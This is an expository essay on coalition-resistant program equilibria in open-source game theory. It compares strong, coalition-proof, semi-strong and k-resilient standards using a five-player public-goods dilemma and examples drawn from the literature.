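# Joint deviations by coalitions in games played by programs that read each other

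## Games played by programs, and what it means to rewrite them together

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of all the programs as input and then chooses an action for the player who submitted it. Such programs can sustain cooperation between selfish players in one-shot games where ordinary play leads to none. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of these games open-source game theory. They have in mind institutions that can read each other's rules as well as software that can read other software.

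Researchers normally test whether this kind of cooperation survives when one player changes programs and the others keep theirs. But several players can also rewrite their programs together, and cooperation that survives every rewrite by one player may not survive a joint one.

### A dilemma for five players

Suppose five players hold one unit each. Every player either keeps the unit or contributes it to a public good. Each contribution pays all five players, including the contributor, a marginal return of m = 0.4. With k contributors, a player who keeps the unit earns 1 + 0.4k and a player who contributes it earns 0.4k.

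| Players who keep | Each keeper earns | Each contributor earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 5.0 |

A contributor gives up one unit and gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6 whatever the others do, but the group as a whole receives 2.0 for each unit contributed. Each player earns 2.0 if all five contribute and 1.0 if nobody does. A lone defector, who keeps their unit while the other four contribute, earns 2.6.

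This is a social dilemma, in which the players' best individual choices lead to a result that everyone likes less than another available one. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the five-player version, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to keep. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

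### Programs that recognise their own text

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described an early way to avoid mutual defection. He imagined a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each program receives its opponent's code as data. His MIRROR program cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Mutual cooperation earns each side 2 points, and mutual defection earns each side 1. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another once, each MIRROR copy scores 13 points and each defector scores 9, because the copies earn 2 against one another and every other game earns both sides 1.

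A program that tried to recognise itself by storing a full copy of its own text would need a copy of the copy, and so on. Howard solved this problem by splitting the program's text into two halves. The first half contains the instructions, and the second repeats the first in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's first half matches the quotation and that the opponent's second half is the same quotation. Howard printed a working version in BASIC, and said in a closing note that R. P. McAfee had reached the result independently in an unpublished 1984 article.

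*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the general definition. Each of n players chooses a program, p₁ to pₙ, and Uᵢ is the payoff that player i expects when all the programs run. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player i can raise Uᵢ by switching to another program pᵢ′ while the other n − 1 programs stay the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, so that every program halts. Programs can also compare their texts without running each other, which avoids the regress in which each of two programs waits for the other's output.

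In the five-player dilemma, the natural choice is a unanimity program, which contributes only if every other program passes its test. Here, the program contributes if the other four programs' texts are identical to its own, and otherwise keeps. Five copies all contribute and earn their owners 2.0 each. If one player submits anything else, the five texts no longer all match, so the four remaining copies keep. The deviator then earns 1.0 by keeping or 0.4 by contributing alone, both less than 2.0. Five copies of the unanimity program are therefore a program equilibrium.

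Five programs that always keep are also an equilibrium, since a player who changes its program alone cannot get any of the others to contribute. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but does not guarantee it.

Text comparison is also brittle. Howard pointed out that a few extra spaces in one line turn a program into a different type, so two near-identical populations would each cooperate internally and defect against the other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria extremely fragile for this reason. Comparing behaviour instead of text would avoid the problem, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Researchers have since built tests on proofs and on simulation.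 The text-comparing version remains the simplest to analyse, because it is always clear which programs pass.

### How much conditional commitment can achieve

Tennenholtz also proved a much broader result, called a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games. Program equilibria can produce every individually rational payoff profile that the players could reach by independently choosing actions or probabilities over actions. A payoff profile is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax level, which is the most a player can secure when all the others choose their strategies to minimize that player's payoff.

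The proof uses one program that all n players submit. The program stores the strategy each player should follow if everyone submits it and, for each player i, the strategies the others should follow to hold i to the minimax level. When it runs, it compares each player's program with its own text, in order from player 1 to player n. If it finds a difference, it carries out its part of the punishment for the first player whose program differs. If it finds none, it plays the agreed strategy.

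In the five-player dilemma the minimax level is 1.0, because the worst the other four can do to a player is keep. The theorem therefore covers full contribution, as well as outcomes in which one named player keeps and the other four contribute and earn 1.6 each, or two named players keep and the other three earn 1.2 each. Once three players keep, the contributors earn 0.8 each, which is less than they could get by keeping. This arithmetic is not Tennenholtz's, but it follows from his condition.

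In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study commitment devices, which include contracts, price guarantees and hired agents as well as programs. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and two flexible lawyers settle amicably. Each device responds to the other device rather than to the action that device chooses. Without that rule, two shops that each promised to undercut the other by $50 would have no consistent pair of prices.

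They prove that every finite two-player game has a single set of devices whose equilibria yield every individually rational payoff pair, including pairs that the players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. The devices are voluntary, in that each player may ignore them and play the original game.

In the construction, each player submits a plan (a probability distribution over the outcomes of the game), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, both fallback actions take effect. In equilibrium, each player picks the number uniformly at random, which makes the fractional part uniform whatever number the other player picks, so neither can change the odds alone. Each player draws the fallback action from their minimax strategy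 against the other, so neither gains by submitting a different plan.

The shared draw matters when good outcomes require the sides to take turns. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 10. A side that fights while the other yields takes all of it. If both fight, each gets 2 on average, and if both yield, neither gets anything. When each side yields independently with probability p, each expects 2 + 6p − 8p², which is at most 3.125. A joint draw that picks one winner with equal odds gives each side 5 on average. Kalai and colleagues use a game with these averages to show what Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover, since his programs randomise separately.

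For more than two players, they remark, without a full proof, that the same technique yields any feasible and individually rational payoff if the punishers can correlate their actions, because the punishers can then draw the punishment jointly. Correlation can make a punishment harsher. In an invented example, two punishers each choose heads or tails, and their target names a side and loses one unit if both chose it. The target loses a quarter of a unit on average if the punishers flip separate fair coins, but half a unit if they share one flip. Correlation makes no difference in the five-player dilemma, because the harshest punishment is for everyone else to keep, which requires no randomness.

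In a footnote to the same paper, Kalai and colleagues mention an independent 2006 study by Monderer and Tennenholtz that uses a similar extension of a game but, in their words, focuses on "strong equilibria rather than a folk theorem". In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can deviate in a way that benefits every member. Neither folk theorem establishes that its equilibria are strong.

### One player at a time

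A coalition is any set of players who may rewrite their programs together, and the grand coalition is the set of all players. In a joint deviation, all members of a coalition change their programs simultaneously, while the other players, called the outsiders, keep theirs. The outsiders' actions may still change, because their programs read the new texts. The deviating group therefore has to work out how the outsiders' programs will react to several unfamiliar texts at once, whereas in an ordinary game it can take everyone else's behaviour as fixed.

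The definition of program equilibrium leaves that reaction open. If two of the five players defect and the other three fail to punish them, each defector earns 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, more than the 2.0 from full contribution. (Three unpunished defectors would earn only 1.8 each, so at m = 0.4 a pair is the largest group that profits in this way.)

It is easy to write a program that fails in this way. The example here is contrived and comes from no published source. The program keeps if exactly one other player's text differs from its own, and contributes otherwise. Five copies earn 2.0 each. A player who switches alone faces four players who keep and earns at most 1.0, so the five copies are a program equilibrium. But if two players switch together to a program that always keeps, each of the other three programs finds two texts that differ from its own and contributes, and the pair earns 2.2 each.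 Five copies of the text-comparing unanimity program are also a program equilibrium, but the same pair would earn only 1.0 each against it, because it keeps whenever any text differs from its own.

This has drawn little attention partly because so much of the work concerns two players. With two players, the only coalition larger than one is the pair itself, and ruling out joint deviations that benefit both only requires that no other outcome be better for both. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restrict their definitions to two players and check cooperation against unilateral deviations. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study in which language models write Python programs that read each other's code, defines equilibrium in the same way. Howard claimed that no small group of invading programs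 could exploit a population of self-recognising ones, but his invaders meet the population in separate two-player games, so two of them never act together against a third player.

In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, an invited paper from 2008, Tennenholtz wrote that a Nash equilibrium "does not take into account joint deviations by coalitions of players". His example was mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player gains by deviating alone but both gain by deviating together. He was discussing ordinary games. His 2004 proof for program games covers only deviations by a single player from the common program.

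The program used in that proof can fail when two players deviate together. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game, built for a different purpose, in which players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 units from one of them to the other. Full cooperation gives everyone 6. Players 2 and 3 can each guarantee themselves only 5, and player 1 can guarantee nothing, so full cooperation is a program equilibrium by Tennenholtz's theorem.

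The rest is a calculation from their payoff table. If players 2 and 3 both switch to programs that always defect, player 1's program reads player 2's program first and punishes player 2, so player 2 gets 5 and player 3 gets 11. If only player 3 switches, player 1's program punishes player 3, and player 2's unchanged program defects as its part of the punishment, so player 2 gets 11 and player 3 gets 5. If players 2 and 3 toss a coin to choose between these two plans before they submit their programs, each expects 8 instead of 6. Player 1 gets nothing either way and has no better punishment, because player 1 can only move units between players 2 and 3.

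## Choosing the standard of stability

In that three-player game, player 2 can do even better by breaking the deal with player 3. Player 3 switches programs whichever way the coin lands, so player 2 gets 11 for certain by never switching. The joint deviation is therefore a serious threat to full cooperation if the pair can enforce the deal, and a much weaker one otherwise.

Game theorists use four main standards to decide which joint deviations make an outcome unstable. The standards differ in how many of the coalition's members have to gain and in whether the deviation itself has to be stable.

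### Four definitions

Let p be a profile of programs, one for each player (or of strategies, in an ordinary game), and let Uᵢ(p) be player i's expected payoff. A deviation by coalition S is any profile p′ that differs from p only in the programs of S's members.

A profile p is a **strong equilibrium** if no coalition has a deviation p′ with Uᵢ(p′) > Uᵢ(p) for every member i. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1959. A coalition can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. It can also be the grand coalition of all players, so no outcome is better for everyone than a strong equilibrium.

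The idea of a **coalition-proof equilibrium** comes from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*. They considered players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Agreements between such players last only if they are self-enforcing, and this applies to agreements to deviate as well. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, spell out which deviations are self-enforcing, starting from the smallest coalitions:

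- Every deviation by one player is self-enforcing, because the coalition contains no smaller group that could upset it.
- A deviation by two players is self-enforcing if neither would gain by changing again alone.
- A deviation by three players is self-enforcing if no member would gain by changing again alone, and no pair has a further deviation that benefits both and is self-enforcing under the rule for pairs.
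- For larger coalitions the rule is the same. No smaller group inside the coalition may have a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that group.

A profile is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes every member better off.

*Congestion games with failures* (Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz, 2011) uses a simpler test, which considers only whether a single member would deviate again. A profile p is a **semi-strong equilibrium** if, for every deviation p′ by every coalition, some member i either does not gain, so Uᵢ(p′) ≤ Uᵢ(p), or could change their own program again to reach a profile p″ with Uᵢ(p″) > Uᵢ(p′).

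Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, illustrate this with three pirates who share 300 coins. If all three cooperate, each gets 100. A lone defector changes nothing, but two who defect together get 150 each and leave the third with nothing. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but two pirates can gain by deviating together. In a second version of the game, pirates can also betray, and a pirate who betrays while exactly one other defects kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. If two pirates agree to defect, each would do better by betraying the other. This makes cooperation semi-strong, but it is still not strong, because two pirates who both defected would get 150 each.

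Coalition-proof and semi-strong equilibrium can differ when a coalition has at least three members. In an invented game, three players each choose to stay, join or cheat, without randomising. If all three join, each gets 2. If two cheat and the third joins, the two who cheat get 3 each and the third gets nothing. In every other case everyone gets 1. The profile in which everybody stays is not semi-strong, because all three would gain by joining together, and none of them could then gain by changing alone. But it is coalition-proof, because the agreement to join is not self-enforcing. Once all three have agreed to join, two of them could agree to cheat, and neither would then want to back out.

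*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) uses a stricter standard, under which a coalition's deviation defeats a profile if any member gains, even if all the others lose. A profile p is a **k-resilient equilibrium** if, for every coalition of at most k players and every deviation p′ by that coalition, Uᵢ(p′) ≤ Uᵢ(p) for every member i. A 1-resilient equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A profile is strongly resilient if it is k-resilient for every k up to n − 1, which excludes the grand coalition of all n players.

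Every strong equilibrium is semi-strong, every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The semi-strong standard is more demanding than the coalition-proof standard because only individual members can discredit a deviation, whereas under the coalition-proof standard subgroups can also do so.

An n-resilient equilibrium is always strong, but a k-resilient one with k below n may not be. Suppose two players each pick left or right, and get 2 each if both pick left, 1 each if both pick right, and nothing otherwise. Both picking right is strongly resilient, because strong resilience covers coalitions of at most n − 1 players, which here means single players, and neither gains by switching alone. But it is neither strong nor coalition-proof, because both would gain by switching to left together, and neither would then gain by switching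 back alone.

### The dilemma without programs

Without programs, everyone in the five-player dilemma keeps in equilibrium and earns 1.0. The table below, calculated from the payoff rule at m = 0.4, shows what a coalition can earn if some or all of its members contribute while the outsiders still keep.

| Players in the coalition | Each earns if all members contribute | One member who keeps while the rest contribute earns | Each of the rest then earns |
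|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

All five players would gain by contributing together, and even three would gain, since they would earn 1.2 each. Universal keeping is therefore not a strong equilibrium. Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and universal keeping is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, so the game has no strong equilibrium. *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proves that the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma has none either, even when the players can coordinate their random choices.

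Universal keeping is nevertheless coalition-proof. A coalition can gain only if at least one member contributes, and any member who contributes would gain by going back to keeping. Since one player can break any such agreement by deviating alone, universal keeping is also semi-strong.

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Moreno and Wooders prove more generally that if repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions leaves a single outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. They add that, in such games, a single member of a coalition can upset any deviation that benefits the coalition.

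Universal keeping is not even 2-resilient. If two players deviate and only one of them contributes, the other earns 1.4 instead of 1.0. The contributor drops to 0.4, but that loss doesn't matter under the definition of resilience.

### The dilemma with unanimity programs

If the five players submit copies of the text-comparing unanimity program, the outsiders keep whenever a coalition deviates. The deviators therefore face the same payoffs as in the table, but compare them with 2.0 instead of 1.0.

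No coalition can make all its members better off. The total payoff of the five players is at most 10.0, so they cannot all earn more than 2.0. If a smaller coalition deviates, every outsider keeps and so earns at least as much as any deviator. The deviators' average payoff is therefore no higher than the average for all five players, which is at most 2.0. This holds for every combination of actions, so randomising does not help the deviators either. The five copies are a strong equilibrium, and therefore also semi-strong and coalition-proof.

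They are also 3-resilient, because no member of a three-player coalition can earn more than 1.8. But they are not 4-resilient. Suppose four players submit new programs, three that always contribute and one that always keeps. The remaining unanimity program keeps too. The coalition member who keeps still earns 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, more than 2.0, while the three who contribute fall from 2.0 to 1.2.

The two standards disagree about this case because three players accept lower payoffs to benefit the fourth. If no player would do that, the deviation is harmless and the profile is fully stable. If some players would, the programs' punishment is too weak to deter them, even though the outsider carries it out in full.

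### What the members can do for each other

Strong equilibrium is the right standard if coalition members can bind one another, for instance through an enforceable contract, because any temptation to leave the deal then makes no difference. In the dilemma without programs, five players with such a contract would all contribute, even though universal keeping is coalition-proof.

If coalition members can talk but cannot bind themselves, the strong standard counts too many deviations. Moreno and Wooders object that it rules out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players could agree to cooperate, even though either would break that agreement. A coalition-proof or semi-strong standard avoids this problem. In a program game, though, a deviating group can write penalties for breaking an agreement into its new programs, so some agreements hold that would fail between players who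 only choose actions.

The choice between the coalition-proof and semi-strong standards depends on whether coalition members can communicate privately with each other. If two members can make a second deal without the third knowing, coalition-proofness is the better standard. If each member can only decide alone whether to keep to the first deal, the semi-strong standard is better. In the invented game above, the possibility of deals between pairs protects the status quo because it makes an agreement by all three to join unreliable.

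Coalition-proofness also limits communication by letting only members of the deviating coalition make further deals, so a deviator cannot team up with an outsider. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, note this limit and say that critics consider strong equilibrium too demanding, particularly where players can communicate privately without restriction. But if a deviator can recruit outsiders, a deviation that passes the coalition-proof test may still not last, and the test may then reject a profile because of it.

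The case for k-resilience depends on whether some members of a coalition would accept a loss to benefit another. Abraham and colleagues argue that they might, because one player could hijack other nodes in a network, threaten other members, or gain enough from the deviation to pay the others to take part. They acknowledge that every member would be better off deviating in a fuller model that included the threats or payments.

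In the four-player deviation against the unanimity programs, the three contributors lose 0.8 each, or 2.4 in total, and the fourth member gains only 0.2, which is too little to compensate them. The deviation makes sense only if the fourth member controls the others without sharing their losses, can threaten them with something worse, or has partners who do not care about their own payoffs. An owner who collected all four programs' payoffs would lose, since the total falls from 8.0 to 5.8. So k-resilience is a useful precaution against hijacked programs, but on its own it is a poor prediction of what willing partners would do.

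The limit k on coalition size also needs a justification. Abraham and colleagues consider it reasonable because large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate. In the five-player example, the result depends on the limit, since the same profile passes with k = 3 and fails with k = 4.

### Coalitions that share a random draw

Players who plan together can also randomise together, and this can change which profiles are stable. Moreno and Wooders model this joint randomisation with a mediator who draws a combination of actions from an agreed distribution and privately recommends to each player their own action. The players may ignore the recommendation. Moreno and Wooders compare a deviating coalition to a group whose members send their recommendations, in unopened envelopes, to a new mediator, who reads them all and draws new instructions for the group.

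Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium extend directly to correlated play. A strong correlated equilibrium is an agreed distribution from which no coalition has a deviation of this kind that benefits all its members. For a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium, this condition only has to hold for self-enforcing deviations, defined by the same recursion as before.

Their main example is a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. If the players cannot coordinate their random choices, the game has three Nash equilibria, and players 1 and 2 can upset all of them:

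- When 1 and 2 both choose heads and 3 chooses tails, 1 and 2 can both switch to tails and get 1 each instead of −1.
- When 1 and 2 both choose tails and 3 chooses heads, they can both switch to heads, with the same result.
- When all three flip fair coins, 1 and 2 get −½ each on average. If they both choose heads instead, they get 0.

None of these equilibria is coalition-proof. The game does have exactly one strong correlated equilibrium, in which players 1 and 2 use one shared coin flip to choose the same side, while player 3 flips separately. Everyone then gets 0 on average. Players 1 and 2 cannot do better against a fair coin, and player 3 cannot do better without knowing how the shared flip landed.

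Shared randomness can also destroy stability. In another of their examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market that has room for only one. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither enters, both get 0. When each firm enters with probability ½, each expects −½, and this is coalition-proof as long as the firms randomise separately. But if they can announce their intentions first, they can reach a better equilibrium, in which each expects −5/16. Each firm announces "Enter" with probability ¾. If the announcements differ, both firms follow them. Otherwise, each enters with probability ½.

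Allowing correlation changes the set of coalition-proof equilibria, and neither set contains the other. Commitment devices like those of Kalai and colleagues can supply a shared random draw, so a claim that a program equilibrium is coalition-proof should state whether deviators can use such a draw to correlate their actions.

### When no profile passes

Finite games always have a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but often no equilibrium meets a stricter standard. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium because both players gain from cooperating. Coalition-proof equilibria always exist in two-player games if the players can correlate their choices, but may not exist in games with three players.

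Moreno and Wooders give a three-player game, taken from Einy and Peleg, in which every outcome either pays all three players nothing or pays them 3, 2 and 0 in some order. Under any proposed agreement, the player with the lowest expected payoff can team up with one of the others so that the two get 2 and 3, and neither would then break their deal. Some pair therefore always has a reason to leave the agreement.

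Similarly, k-resilient equilibria do not exist in general for k above 1, according to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides on solution concepts. The slides give an example of a Nash equilibrium that is not 2-resilient. Everyone plays 0 and gets 1, but if exactly two players switch to 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing.

In some games, an equilibrium can resist much larger coalitions. Abraham and colleagues construct a protocol for players who each hold a share of a secret and need everyone's share to recover it. In each round, a mediator gives the players new shares, which encode the real secret only with some small probability, and the players then send these shares to each other. A player who withholds a share might learn the secret alone, but will more likely end the game before anyone learns it. If the probability is set suitably, the protocol is (n − 1)-resilient.

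Semi-strong equilibria also exist in some games that have no strong equilibrium. Penn and colleagues study players who share unreliable service providers and can send the same task to several as insurance. These games may have no strong equilibrium, but every Nash equilibrium that minimises the players' total expected cost is semi-strong. Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz prove in *Pay or Play* that a semi-strong equilibrium always exists when each player chooses between an action with a fixed payoff and one whose payoff depends on the others. Geffner and Tennenholtz show that a designer who can add actions to a game with bounded payoffs can make any of its Nash equilibria semi-strong, much as betrayal does for the pirates.

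Liu and colleagues instead look for a correlated strategy, a probability distribution over combinations of actions, that gives coalitions the least reason to deviate. For each coalition and each joint action it could switch to, they calculate how much its members would gain on average. The largest such average is the strategy's score, and a minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE) is a correlated strategy with the lowest possible score. One always exists because the score varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of strategies and so must reach a minimum.

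This standard gives up immunity to deviation. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. The MASE picks one player to defect and the other to cooperate, with equal odds, so each expects 0.5. Either player could get 0.6 by always defecting, and the pair could get 0.6 each by always cooperating. The MASE is not stable even against deviations by one player, but neither a single player nor the pair can gain more than 0.1 on average by deviating. Under mutual defection, the pair could gain an average of 0.4 by switching to cooperation.

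Averaging also assumes that one member's gain can make up for another's loss. This suits coalitions that can redistribute their payoffs, but it misses deviations in which some members sacrifice their own payoffs to benefit others. Such a deviation breaks 4-resilience in the five-player dilemma, even though it lowers the coalition's average from 2.0 to 1.45.

A MASE can also be hard to find. Liu and colleagues prove that computing even an approximate one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The problem is hard even if only single players can deviate, because the task is to find a strategy with the smallest possible gain from deviating, rather than any strategy for which that gain is at most zero. They also give an algorithm that uses a graph linking two players whenever both affect the same person's payoff. Its running time grows exponentially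 with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. They prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable under a standard assumption in complexity theory. In a public-goods game everyone affects everyone's payoff, so the treewidth is as large as it can be, though a game as symmetric as the five-player dilemma is easy to solve by hand.

Without programs, each player in that dilemma contributes with probability 5/8 under the MASE and has an expected payoff of 1.625. A player who switches to always keeping gains 0.375, and each of the five gains the same amount if they all agree to contribute. (This is a calculation from the definition of MASE, not a result in the paper.) With five unanimity programs, the corresponding score is zero because no coalition can raise its average payoff above 2.0.

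## Working out what each coalition can secure

Unanimity programs protect full contribution against every coalition in the five-player dilemma. To test other outcomes or other games, we need to know each coalition's coalitional value, which is the total payoff it can secure for itself against the outsiders' harshest reply.

### Values in the five-player dilemma

Calculating a value means finding the outsiders' most damaging reply and then the coalition's best joint response to it. In the dilemma, the most damaging reply is always to keep, because an outsider's contribution adds 0.4 to every member's payoff whatever the members do.

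If the outsiders keep their units, a coalition of s players gets back 0.4s units in total for each unit its members contribute. Contributing therefore raises the coalition's total payoff only if it has at least three members.

| Players in the coalition | Total if all members keep | Total if all members contribute | Coalitional value | Value per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
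| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

No coalition has a higher value per head than the full group, so full contribution passes. The same is true with n players and any m between 1/n and 1, not just m = 0.4, because a coalition of s players can secure 1 or ms per head, whichever is larger, and neither exceeds the mn that everyone gets from full contribution.

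Other program equilibria fail the same test. Suppose four players each contribute with probability ½ and the fifth always keeps. The four expect 1.3 each and the fifth expects 1.8. All five expect more than the minimax level of 1.0, so this outcome is a program equilibrium by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. But the equilibrium is not strong, because the four could contribute for certain and get 1.6 each, even if the fifth still keeps.

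Some very unequal outcomes pass. If one named player keeps and the other four contribute, the four get 1.6 each, which is what they can secure without the fifth, so they gain nothing by leaving. The fifth player won't join any deviation because it already gets 2.6, the highest payoff in the game.

An outcome with two named keepers is also a strong equilibrium. The three contributors get 1.2 each, which is again what they can secure together without the keepers. To do better they would have to recruit a keeper, who already gets 2.2 and could get more only if the other keeper contributed. The two keepers together get back only 0.8 of each unit they contribute, so they cannot both gain. Strong equilibrium therefore rules out wasteful outcomes in this game but still allows free riding.

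These outcomes are in the core, the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting on its own. An outcome is in the core if every coalition already receives at least its coalitional value. When players cannot transfer payoffs, an outcome can be in the core without meeting this condition. In the outcome with two keepers, for example, the three contributors and one keeper together get 5.8 and could secure 6.4, but only if the keeper accepted less than its current 2.2. Side payments from the contributors could make up the keeper's loss.

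### A condition for any game, and programs that meet it

No published paper appears to prove a theorem about strong program equilibria as such. The following condition is a derivation from the definitions.

Let x be an outcome that gives each player i an expected payoff of xᵢ. Programs can sustain x against every coalition if, for each coalition S, the players outside S have a joint reply r(S) such that, whatever the members of S do, at least one member i gets no more than xᵢ. The reply does not have to stop every member from gaining, because a deviation defeats a strong equilibrium only if all the members gain.

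To sustain x, all players submit the same program. It stores the agreed strategies and a list of replies, and runs in three steps:

1. Compare the other players' texts with its own, and let D be the set of players whose texts differ.
2. If D is empty, play its own player's part of the agreed outcome.
3. Otherwise, play its own player's part of r(D).

Suppose a coalition deviates, and let D be the set of members who changed their programs' texts. Everyone else's program, including that of any coalition member who kept the old text, carries out r(D). Some player in D then gets no more than before, so the deviation does not benefit every member of the coalition.

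Tennenholtz's program stores one punishment for each player and acts on the first difference it finds. The program above stores one for each possible set of deviators, so with five players it has 30 entries instead of five. In the dilemma every entry is "keep", so the much simpler unanimity program is enough.

If the best reply in another game is random, the outsiders may need a shared random draw, which they must hide from the deviating programs until those programs have acted. A random number written into a program's text would not work, because the deviators' programs could read it.

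The grand coalition is a special case because it has no outsiders. Once all the players have rewritten their programs, no copy of the original remains to punish anyone, so the condition requires that no feasible outcome gives every player more than x. Universal keeping fails this test, however harshly the programs supporting it punish deviations.

The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each extra player, from 31 with five players to 1,023 with ten. In the dilemma, symmetry means that only a coalition's size matters, so it is enough to check one coalition of each size. When two groups with no players in common play unconnected games, each group can also be checked by itself. Aumann (1961) shows in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* that the core of the two games combined consists of every pairing of a core outcome from one with a core outcome from the other.

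### Whether the coalition moves first or second

So far, the outsiders' reply has depended only on who deviated. It could also depend on what the deviators are about to do. Aumann distinguished two senses in which a coalition can enforce a payoff for its members, which correspond to these two kinds of reply.

A coalition is α-effective for a set of payoffs if it has one joint strategy that gives each member at least the stated payoff, whatever the outsiders do. It is β-effective if, for every strategy of the outsiders, it has some joint strategy that achieves this. The β condition is easier to meet because the coalition can respond to the outsiders' strategy instead of committing first. Coalitions can therefore block at least as many outcomes under β-effectiveness, so the β-core lies inside the α-core.

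The gap is as wide as possible in the following invented game. A pair of players jointly chooses heads or tails, and one outsider separately chooses heads or tails. The pair earns 2 in total if the two choices match and nothing if they differ.

| Information | The pair's total |
|---|---|
| The outsider reads the pair's fixed choice and then replies | 0 |
| The pair reads the outsider's fixed choice and then answers | 2 |
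| Both sides randomise evenly, and neither sees the other's draw | 1 |

If an agreement gives each member of the pair 0.6, they will abandon it when they can answer a fixed reply, because each can then get 1. They will keep to it in the other two cases, where abandoning it would get each of them nothing or 0.5.

Hidden randomisation removes the gap for the pair's total payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if both sides may randomise, the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which its opponent can hold it. But in a coalition with several members, each member has to gain. Aumann points out that the two notions therefore agree in every two-player game but can differ in larger games, even with randomisation.

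In his example, players 1 and 2 jointly choose between two moves, and player 3 also has two moves. If everyone takes the first move, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1. If everyone takes the second, the payoffs are reversed. If the pair's move differs from player 3's, players 1 and 2 both get 0. If the pair knows that player 3 takes the first move with probability q, it can take its first move with probability 1 − q, which gives both members an expected payoff of 0. If the pair has to commit first, player 3 can choose a reply that makes one of them lose, so the best equal payoff the pair can guarantee is −½ each.

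### What the programs can read

A program that only compares texts can detect which players have changed their programs, but not what the new programs will do. It therefore replies to a given set of deviators in the same way whatever they do, and they can read that reply and choose their actions accordingly. Such programs protect outcomes in the beta core. A program that analyses or simulates the new texts may be able to predict what the deviators will do and reply to that, which would let it also protect outcomes that are in the alpha core but not the beta core.

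Full cooperation is an outcome of this kind in the three-player game described by Cooper and colleagues. Everyone gets 6, but players 2 and 3 can each defect and take 8 instead of giving all three players 3. Player 1 can only move 3 units between players 2 and 3.

Suppose that player 1's program detects only that the texts of players 2 and 3 have both changed, and always responds by taking 3 units from player 2. Players 2 and 3 can submit programs that share a coin flip when they run. On heads both defect, and they get 5 and 11 respectively. On tails only player 2 defects, and they get 8 and 6. They average 6.5 and 8.5, so both gain. If player 1's program instead uses a fair coin to choose which of them to take from, both can defect and expect 8 each. Every other fixed reply also leaves the pair some profitable plan, so full cooperation is outside the beta core.

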